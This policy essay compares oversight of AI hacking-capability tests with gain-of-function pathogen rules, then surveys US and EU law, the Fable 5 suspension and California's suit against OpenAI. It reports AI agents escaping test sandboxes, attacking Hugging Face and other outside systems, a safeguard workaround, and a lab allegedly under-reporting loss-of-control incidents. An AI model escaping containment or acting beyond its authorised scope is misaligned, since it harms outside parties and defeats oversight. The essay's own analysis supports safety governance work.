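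A lab that publishes only its time limits and number of attempts could give the model poor tools, allow 50 attempts, and still appear thorough. Someone outside the lab therefore needs to see the full method, even if the public doesn't.

### Who should see what

Labs and evaluators could apply these distinctions by giving different material to the public, to vetted researchers and to governments:

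| Output | Public | Vetted researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Results with and without safeguards | Results of every run | Early warning of a large jump |
| Task descriptions | Skills tested and type of target | Full descriptions | Full descriptions |
| Tasks | Retired tasks based on patched flaws | Current tasks, in a secure environment | Current tasks needed for official tests |
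| Transcripts | Edited extracts | Full records without passwords or unpatched flaws | Records needed to investigate a serious incident |
| Working exploits | Usually none | Only those needed to check a claim | Only those needed for defence, after the maker knows |
| Elicitation methods | Time, attempts, types of tools and any extra training | Exact instructions and tools | New methods that greatly increase the danger |

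The most dangerous material should go to the fewest people. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking an exploit, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten holders and 63% with a hundred. The risk of leaks is no reason to restrict scores, since labs should publish those anyway.

Vetting should depend on a researcher's competence and security, and the lab should not have the only say, because it could shut out its critics. Access of this kind is already practical. The ExploitGym researchers could test models without filters because OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for approved security work. Researchers who accept confidential material should keep the right to publish their conclusions, including that a test was too weak to support the lab's claims.

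Governments need some information before release, but they shouldn't receive everything automatically. A lab should report a new flaw to the software's maker before sharing an exploit with an intelligence agency.

Much of this material becomes safer to publish with time, such as exploits for flaws that most users have patched and tasks that an evaluator has replaced. But if a test harms an outsider, the lab should tell the victim at once and promptly publish an account of what happened, leaving out only the details that would help someone repeat the attack.

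## What gain-of-function oversight shows

For 15 years, biologists have argued over whether scientists should make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Both sides of the dispute over hacking tests borrow from that argument. The US government has responded to it by writing, suspending and replacing rules several times, so anyone drafting rules for AI tests can see how earlier attempts worked out.

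"Gain of function" is a much broader term than the debate over it suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines it as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. That includes bacteria engineered to produce insulin, which hardly anyone objects to. The dispute is about research that makes pathogens better at infecting, spreading or killing.

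### From the bird flu experiments to a ban

In 2011, two research teams announced that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread on its own. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin used a hybrid of bird flu and the 2009 pandemic flu. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

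The first dispute was over publication. In December 2011, a biosecurity board that advises the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the two papers without their methods. Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. The board reversed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to the journal. By the end of June, both papers had been published in full.

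Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the experiments resumed in January 2013, a month before the government published new rules for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins. The board could advise on what to publish, but the viruses already existed by the time it met. Later rules tried to move the decision ahead of the experiment.

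The next change followed accidents in 2014. Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and one of the agency's laboratories sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that the White House responded to the accidents by asking expert groups to evaluate the whole safety system. In October it also paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The accidents had not involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to believe that good laboratories did not make such mistakes.

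The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review framework. NIH, part of the department, decided which funding proposals might create a dangerous pathogen and referred those to a departmental committee, which reviewed only a handful in the years that followed. NIH staff decided that a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the framework, so the committee never reviewed it. After Covid-19, this became the best-known complaint about the system.

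In May 2024, the White House announced a replacement policy. It used the term "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because "gain of function" was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than those proposed the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government for doing too little, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He wanted the public to learn more about the risky projects under review.

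Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. NIH withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy, and two months later the Congressional Research Service (2025) could not tell whether the older rules applied in the meantime. The administration released the new policy on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months after the order's deadline.

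### How the 2026 policy works

The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment has to meet two conditions to count. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
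- helping it resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the experiment must be one that could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy gives the example of an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system stops working properly. Harm to farming, the economy, national security or the environment also counts, and an information hazard can count too.

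The first condition is so broad that the second almost entirely determines which research the policy covers. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, such as ordinary bread mould. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, complained that the seven outcomes could include routine work such as giving harmless microbes resistance to antibiotics. The second condition should exclude most such work, but it has no numerical limit, and a scientist who misjudges whether a project meets it could lose federal funding for up to five years.

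Research counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if it might produce one of the seven outcomes but does not clearly qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can still fund it after a review. The category includes only research where relevant experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome, which excludes results that are possible but very unlikely.

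The lead scientist classifies the work first and must attest to the classification in writing before applying for money. An official at the university or company then certifies the application, and the institution also attests that the classification is correct. If the work is potentially dangerous, an internal committee of at least five experts helps the scientist analyse its risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the proposal, it needs a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must explain how the scientists will avoid doing dangerous gain-of-function research, so a plan for doing it safely does not qualify.

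The assessment then goes to an independent review body that serves all the federal funding agencies. The body should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or an urgent national security case. Its members are officials and outside experts without conflicts of interest, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It reports publicly each year and may audit up to 25% of the attestations by scientists that their work falls outside the rules.

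After receiving funding, scientists must keep checking whether their work has become dangerous gain-of-function research. If it may have, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding, and a false attestation may also bring penalties under other federal laws.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's official summary, calls the policy "a single, clear standard", but the text is less clear. Its opening says some research should not happen "in any circumstance", while a footnote says to weigh the possible medical benefits against the harm. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue detailed guidance, and another gives them 120. Lipsitch, who supports stricter rules, said in a report excerpted by SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research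 Draw Mixed Reviews* that the outcome could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

Projects already under suspension must wait for that guidance and for the new review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, and Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd first target for a policy about pandemics.

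### How likely is a laboratory accident?

People who want strict rules need some idea of how likely an accident is. In a 2014 article in the journal *mBio*, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, multiplied two numbers:

chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year = infections per laboratory-year × chance that one infection starts a pandemic

US records of high-containment laboratories showed four staff infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of how a new flu virus would spread from one infected person put the chance of a widespread outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of between 0.01% and about 0.12% that a laboratory starts such an outbreak in a given year.

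This small risk adds up across laboratories and years, just as a model's chance of success at a hacking task adds up over repeated attempts. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 11% chance of an event that could kill millions of people.

Fouchier replied the following year that these records did not apply to his laboratory in Rotterdam. His staff were vaccinated and worked with sealed equipment, and the infections in the records came from other organisms. Allowing for these protections, he calculated that his experiments would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate amounts to once in 10,000 years, more than three million times as often.

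Fouchier fairly objected to judging an unusually careful laboratory by average ones. But his estimate of once in 33 billion years depends on his calculation being right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he overlooked something and the true risk is the other side's lowest estimate, 0.0001 a year. The risk is then at least 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million a year, 33,000 times his estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that his reasoning is mistaken. OpenAI's restricted network failed in July for a similar reason, an unknown flaw in software it relied on.

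Defenders of the experiments also argued that a risk estimate leaves out the benefits. They said that if scientists know which mutations help bird flu spread, they can watch for them in nature and choose better vaccine candidates. Critics answered that safer methods, such as studying single proteins or weakened viruses, could provide much of this benefit. The two sides never agreed on how much the experiments had improved surveillance or vaccines, so even an agreed accident rate would not have settled the dispute.

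The new ban has revived the argument about the benefits of gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that stopping several broadly defined kinds of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training.

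The same multiplication could apply to hacking tests, with escapes per test as the first number and the chance that an escape causes serious harm as the second. The first has been high in some tests, such as AISI's, where agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The second has been low so far, since none of the known escapes caused anything like a pandemic. But past rates are an even poorer guide for AI tests than for pathogen laboratories, because AI models, unlike stored flu viruses, become more capable between one experiment and the next.

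### Does the label fit AI tests?

Several writers apply the label "gain-of-function" to at least some AI work. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* compares deliberately training dangerously capable models for safety research to gain-of-function research in virology. It describes this training as most concerning when the models are also highly capable in general, or when the work would count as a new research result in its own right. It describes retraining an existing model by known methods as less concerning.

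A reply to the forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* noted that the disputed experiments in biology give pathogens a few specific functions. It suggested looking for equally specific functions in AI, and named finding zero-days as one that developers should not train. The post itself had proposed asking whether the new ability is one that "no sane person wants" an AI system to have. Hacking would not fit that description, because the people who defend computer systems want it too.

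Other people in AI safety reject the comparison for most tests. They argue that asking a model to attempt an attack gives it no new ability, and that an AI company will build the model whether or not anyone tests it, whereas a dangerous virus may never exist unless a laboratory makes it. They would judge each experiment by its benefits and drawbacks, and they think an alarming name makes that harder. One commenter on the forum post called all technological development gain-of-function research on matter, which would make the label useless.

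The line between creating a new ability and revealing a hidden one is not always clear. Careful prompting can bring out an ability that nobody had seen before, and whether it was new or hidden makes little difference to a person using the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that assessing some hazards requires testers to elicit dangerous abilities, including hacking skills, and lists better ways to do this as a goal for research.

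In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) retells the year's AI incidents as a satire about virus laboratories whose creations keep escaping and whose owners boast about how dangerous those creations are. She says that institutional, local and federal rules govern real virology, and that the public would never let the laboratories in her story regulate themselves. Her objection to self-regulation applies whether or not hacking tests count as gain-of-function research. But the satire relies on treating a software agent like a virus, and the two behave quite differently after they escape.

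### How the two kinds of work compare

Fouchier's team made something that did not exist before. Further training aimed at hacking also does this, but a full-strength test usually leaves the model unchanged, so the label "gain-of-function" fits the training much better than the test. A definition like the 2026 policy's would cover more, because it includes work with a "substantial risk" of an unintended dangerous outcome. General training in coding has already made models much better at building exploits, so under such a definition the main concern would be a lab's ordinary training runs rather than most of its tests.

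AI models are more likely than viruses to escape containment. A virus escapes by accident, through a torn glove or a contaminated sample, so biologists can rely on a filter that has worked many times before. An AI lab can't rely on a sandbox's record in the same way, because the next model may be better at breaking out.

However, an attack that escapes a model test is easier to stop than a virus that escapes a laboratory. Closing the laboratory does not stop a virus that an infected person has already carried out. In the known test incidents, the models were still running on machines that the testers or their contractors controlled, so the testers could stop the attack by ending the run once they noticed it. This advantage would disappear if a model copied its own files to machines outside their control.

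A hacking agent can also do harm faster. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, notes that a model can find a flaw, write an exploit and use it directly, while someone who wants to misuse biological advice still has to get materials and do laboratory work. An escaped virus has no such delay, but it takes days to pass from one person to the next, whereas a malicious software package from one of Anthropic's tests reached 15 systems in about an hour. Still, a pandemic can kill millions of people, while the test incidents have mostly caused losses of data and working time. Most people would accept a higher chance of an incident like these than of a pandemic.

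Software is also easier to repair. An administrator can wipe a compromised computer, restore its files and install a patch, often on the same day. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, a record, and they did not end the spread. But many organisations patch slowly or not at all, nobody can make stolen data secret again, and some of the harm from an attack that shuts down a hospital may be permanent.

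Defenders gain more directly from hacking tests than from pathogen research. The bird flu experiments gave health officials a list of mutations to watch for, in the hope that the virus would evolve similarly in nature. When a model finds a zero-day in a browser, the browser's maker can fix the flaw, and nobody can use it against an updated copy. This is the best argument for treating hacking tests more leniently than pathogen research, but it applies only when the lab tests real software and promptly reports the flaws it finds.

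The argument that others will do the work anyway is also stronger for AI than for gain-of-function research. Few laboratories could have repeated the bird flu experiments in 2011, and H5N1 had infected people since 1997 without spreading easily among them. If no laboratory had made the airborne version, it might never have appeared. In AI, rivals are already close behind, so a lab that gives up testing prevents very little. Competition does not justify poor containment, though, because a lab can keep its tests off the internet whatever its rivals do.

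The comparison with gain-of-function research supports strict limits on training models to hack and looser rules for measuring what they can already do. It does not support leaving either to the lab's own judgment. Containment is harder for AI than for pathogens, and researchers in both fields tend to underestimate the risk of work they care about.

### What went wrong with the rules

Vague definitions have caused trouble at every stage. The 2025 order brought back the term "gain-of-function", which the government had just dropped, and put "dangerous" in front of it. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts thought the order's wording could stop low-risk research with high potential benefits. A rule against work that makes AI models more dangerous would have the same problem, since almost any improvement in a model's coding could count.

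US rules relied for years on lists of named pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the 2026 policy as a move away from such lists and towards judging the possible consequences. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI tests in biology. They acknowledge that lists are easy to follow, but think lists miss new dangers and make people feel safer than they should. They want testers to look for specific abilities, starting with those that could cause the most harm.

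For hacking, this suggests a rule that names both the activity and the ability. "Training a model to build exploits for hardened software" is much easier to apply than "dangerous cyber research". It would exclude ordinary coding training and routine tests of older models. Someone would have to update the list of abilities as models improve, but that is less work than arguing over the meaning of "dangerous" each time.

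The long gaps did a different kind of damage by leaving researchers with suspended projects unsure whether to wait, change their methods or let their staff go. The funding pause that began in 2014 lasted more than three years, and the 2025 order left universities without a replacement policy for almost 15 months.

A gap like that would be worse for hacking tests, because stopping a biology experiment prevents the new pathogen from being created, while a model still exists after a lab stops testing it, and the company may go on training or selling it. If a government suspended hacking tests for a year while it wrote rules, there would be a year of new models whose full hacking ability nobody had measured. The government should keep the old rule in force until the new one is ready, or suspend the release of untested models too.

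Another weakness was that the same people often funded and judged the research. Under the 2017 framework, NIH staff decided which of their own grants needed further review. The 2026 policy is better because one body reviews proposals for every agency. But the funding agencies set up that body, government officials sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. The scientist who wants the grant also makes the first judgment. Audits can catch false declarations, but the policy sets a maximum for audits and no minimum, so a review body with little money could do almost none.

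The US Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board to review federal funding for high-risk research, moving the decision further from the agencies that want the research done. An AI lab has a stronger interest in the result of a review than NIH had in a grant, because a bad result can delay a product worth billions of dollars. If the lab's own managers can overrule the review, it deserves less trust than the system that NIH's critics found inadequate.

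The most serious gap is in oversight of privately funded gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law covers laboratory safety, and that privately funded research mostly falls outside federal policy unless it involves certain listed pathogens and toxins. The 2026 policy extends federal oversight only a little. Institutions that take federal money for biology must also report their privately funded work of this kind each year. The policy only strongly encourages other institutions to follow similar procedures, though it suggests that refusing may count against them if they later seek a federal grant or contract. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

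Rules that cover only federally funded research leave a small gap in biology as long as universities with federal grants do most of the research. The gap would be much larger for AI, because frontier labs pay for their models with private investment and sales. A ban on federal funding for hacking elicitation would stop some university projects, including the kind that exposed weak testing at the labs, but would not restrict the labs themselves.

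Even a rule about the research itself could miss AI because of how its scope is defined. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor how AI is changing biology. *Five Things* objected that taxpayers could still fund the design of a weapon as long as nobody built it. The exemption makes some sense in biology, because a design can't infect anyone until a laboratory makes it. A rule for hacking tests has to cover computational work, because an exploit can do harm without a laboratory.

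The duty to stop and report is easier to copy. Biologists must halt an experiment as soon as it may have exceeded its permitted limits and tell the funder within a day, even if no one yet knows exactly what happened. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's staff would have had to stop their test on 27 June, the day of the first alert and two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

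## Who authorises these tests today

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier lab to get permission before testing how well a model can hack. The lab decides when to start, which protections to switch off and when to stop. Outsiders can influence these decisions through testing agreements and rules about release, and courts may get involved after an accident.

### Approval inside the company

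Under OpenAI's published framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, decides on a release. A board committee oversees the process. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico article, reports that OpenAI also signed a binding agreement with California when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

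There is no comparable procedure for starting a hacking test, and the framework doesn't require anyone in particular to approve one. The Critical level restricts work inside the company, but only after someone suspects that a model has reached it. In August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra had.

Research and engineering staff therefore make choices that can affect people outside the company. They pick the tasks and decide how long the runs last and whether an alert is serious. Letting the test continue after the alert of 27 June might have been a sensible way to handle an ordinary computer fault, but it meant a few OpenAI employees accepted a risk on behalf of companies that knew nothing about the test.

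OpenAI's new 30-minute rule leaves less to the judgment of whoever is on call, and Anthropic's rules of 31 August set conditions that every test must meet. Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. A biologist seeking US government funding for pathogen research must at least classify the work in writing first.

Formal approval might not have prevented the July incident, because a manager would have seen a sandbox with no direct internet access and probably approved the plan. Requiring a second approval before the restart on 7 July could have helped more, because OpenAI knew by then that its agents had taken over the package service.

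### Testing by agreement

When a lab hires a contractor, the two share control of the test. The lab supplies the model and can cut off access to it, while the contractor usually builds the simulated network and runs the machines. Either can stop a run, but each may assume the other has checked something important. Anthropic and Irregular could both have stopped the tests that reached real companies, but neither knew that the machines were online.

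Government institutes also test by agreement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says that CAISI, the US institute, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for national security risks, including hacking. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review and that the White House was urging Meta to join them. Britain's AISI also depends on the labs' cooperation. An institute can pause its own tests, as AISI did in July, but it cannot order a lab to stop testing.

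Axios reported in July that leading labs were also pushing back against this largely ad hoc process. They had some reason to object, because a company can't easily plan a release around tests whose timing and standards it doesn't know.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump tried to make the process more regular with an executive order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark for measuring advanced hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers whose models might score highly on it.

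The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. A developer that takes part can:

- ask whether a model still under development qualifies
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose the partners that get early access

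The NSA's role makes the decision hard to contest. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set a deadline for answering a developer. The government shares its assessments only "as appropriate", so a company that disagrees with the result may not know which tasks its model attempted or how close the model came to the threshold.

The 30-day period was a compromise. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a version with a 90-day period. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the change in length as the only substantive difference between the two versions. Thirty days is long enough to run tests that already exist. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range in four days, but it had spent five months preparing the range. If a model beats every test the government has ready, the government will not have time to build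 a harder one before the release.

The order covers government tests before release but has no rules for a company's own tests. It doesn't require a lab to isolate an agent, monitor it or report an escape. A developer may show the government an unfinished model, but the 30-day period depends on a planned release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so it would not have had to submit that model even if the framework had been compulsory and already in force.

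The order expressly avoids creating a licensing system. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* adds that the order creates no new civil liability. Taking part may still be less voluntary than it sounds. Davis Wright Tremaine says officials could use the review period to win concessions from developers. Wilson Sonsini notes that the president can demand information from companies under other laws, as the Biden administration did.

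### The framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reported staff-level talks with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The White House did not confirm which companies would take part. The framework gives the White House no power to delay a release.

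*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A month later, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and the right that wanted the government to publish the document. Open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview that larger companies received.

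On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Unlike the benchmark, the framework sets terms between the government and private companies. Unless the public can see those terms, it can't tell what a lab agrees to when it takes part, or what happens if the lab's model does alarmingly well in the tests.

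### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could stop a release by other means. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Glasswing partners.

IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported that researchers at Amazon, working through several prompts in turn, had obtained information from Fable 5 that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the results. It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the test. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and ordered Anthropic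 to suspend access.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. A source told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

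The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's prompts only led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

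The outcome of the dispute fits Anthropic's account better. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. If the workaround had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, a filter aimed at one technique would have been a weak remedy. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. But most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look minor. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing.

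The government did not publish its letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but a ban covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. The June order did not prevent the ban, because its clause against licensing does not address export controls.

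When the restrictions ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, CyberScoop reported. In practice, the department had approved a commercial AI model without a public standard or procedure. Other labs could not tell from the episode how serious a workaround has to be before the government acts.

The directive could also have obstructed safety testing. As Anthropic described it, the ban on foreign nationals would have covered the company's foreign researchers and most of AISI's staff in Britain. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A government that fears a model's hacking ability should exempt the people who are trying to measure that ability.

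### What the European Union requires

European law comes closer to requiring elicitation than to restricting it. The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that sell the most powerful general models in the EU. They must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model behave dangerously. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

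OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter lists cyber offence among the risks that every signatory has to assess. It also requires testers to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of a model deliberately performing badly. They can adjust the computing budget, tools and instructions, or train the model further. Their elicitation effort should at least match what a realistic attacker could manage.

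A lab that tested only the released product, with its safeguards on, would probably fall short of this standard. A company has to document its methods and results, but the code doesn't require it to get the Commission's approval for each test. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

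Lawyers disagree about whether these powers cover accidents during testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Read literally, this exemption covers the tests most likely to go wrong, since labs run them before release. Others argue that companies are expected under the Act to evaluate powerful models before selling them, so it would be strange if those evaluations fell outside the law altogether. The code also describes risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's development.

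The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion may not apply to OpenAI's test, because the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory or simulation and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside one. The exemption may also cover only one of the two models OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so OpenAI would find it harder to call that model's test pre-market research. OpenAI has a stronger case for exempting the research model, which was never on sale, although that model did most of the damage.

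The Commission may soon have to take a position. Euronews reported in October that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

### Why consent to a hacking test has limits

Ordinary computer crime law already applies to anyone who breaks into a computer. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is similar and requires the intruder to know the access is unauthorised.

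Companies regularly pay security experts to attack their systems, a practice called penetration testing. The attack is lawful because someone entitled to control the system has agreed to it. A good contract lists the addresses the testers may attack, the methods they may use, the dates of the test and a person to call if something goes wrong. A tester who strays onto another company's server is no longer covered, because the client can't give permission for a computer it doesn't control.

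Even a signed contract may not protect testers if the client's authority is in doubt. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired two testers from the company Coalfire to check the security of its buildings. A county sheriff arrested them inside a courthouse at night and disputed the state's right to authorise the break-in. The testers spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

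Even for a safety evaluation, OpenAI could not give its agents permission to enter Hugging Face, though it could let them attack machines that it owned. Likewise, Anthropic and Irregular could not authorise access to the companies that their tests reached by mistake.

It is much harder to say who committed a crime. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that a foreign state that deliberately did the same thing would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But OpenAI's staff did not know the attack was happening. The agents chose Hugging Face as the target, and the law does not treat software as a person who can commit a crime.

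Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI was reckless to restart the test on 7 July. But under the US law, recklessness matters mainly to the damage that follows an intentional intrusion, and it doesn't easily replace the intent to break in. The June order made crimes involving AI agents a priority for the attorney general, but it did not change what prosecutors have to prove.

Victims may have a better chance in civil court. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some civil claims, but excludes those for negligently designed software. A victim could instead bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law and argue that the lab failed to take reasonable care. The victim would not need to show that anyone at the lab intended the attack.

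### California's case against OpenAI

In California, by contrast, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

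The unfair competition claim includes an accusation of deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls the company itself a public nuisance.

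The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warnings in May and June are good evidence that another escape was foreseeable. It is less clear that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in attacking another company.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. Other labs have had similar accidents, but that is a weak answer to the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own statements misled people. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 would matter most if the undisclosed ones were serious and OpenAI had given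 the public a different impression.

California wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and return money or profits it gained through them. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, and there were a million of them, the total would be $5 billion.

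If California wins only its deception claim, labs could keep running the same tests as long as they described them honestly. A win on the public nuisance claim could let a judge decide how OpenAI must contain its models, and other labs would probably follow the same rules to avoid being sued. Those would be the first binding American rules for such tests, and they would be based on the evidence in one company's case.

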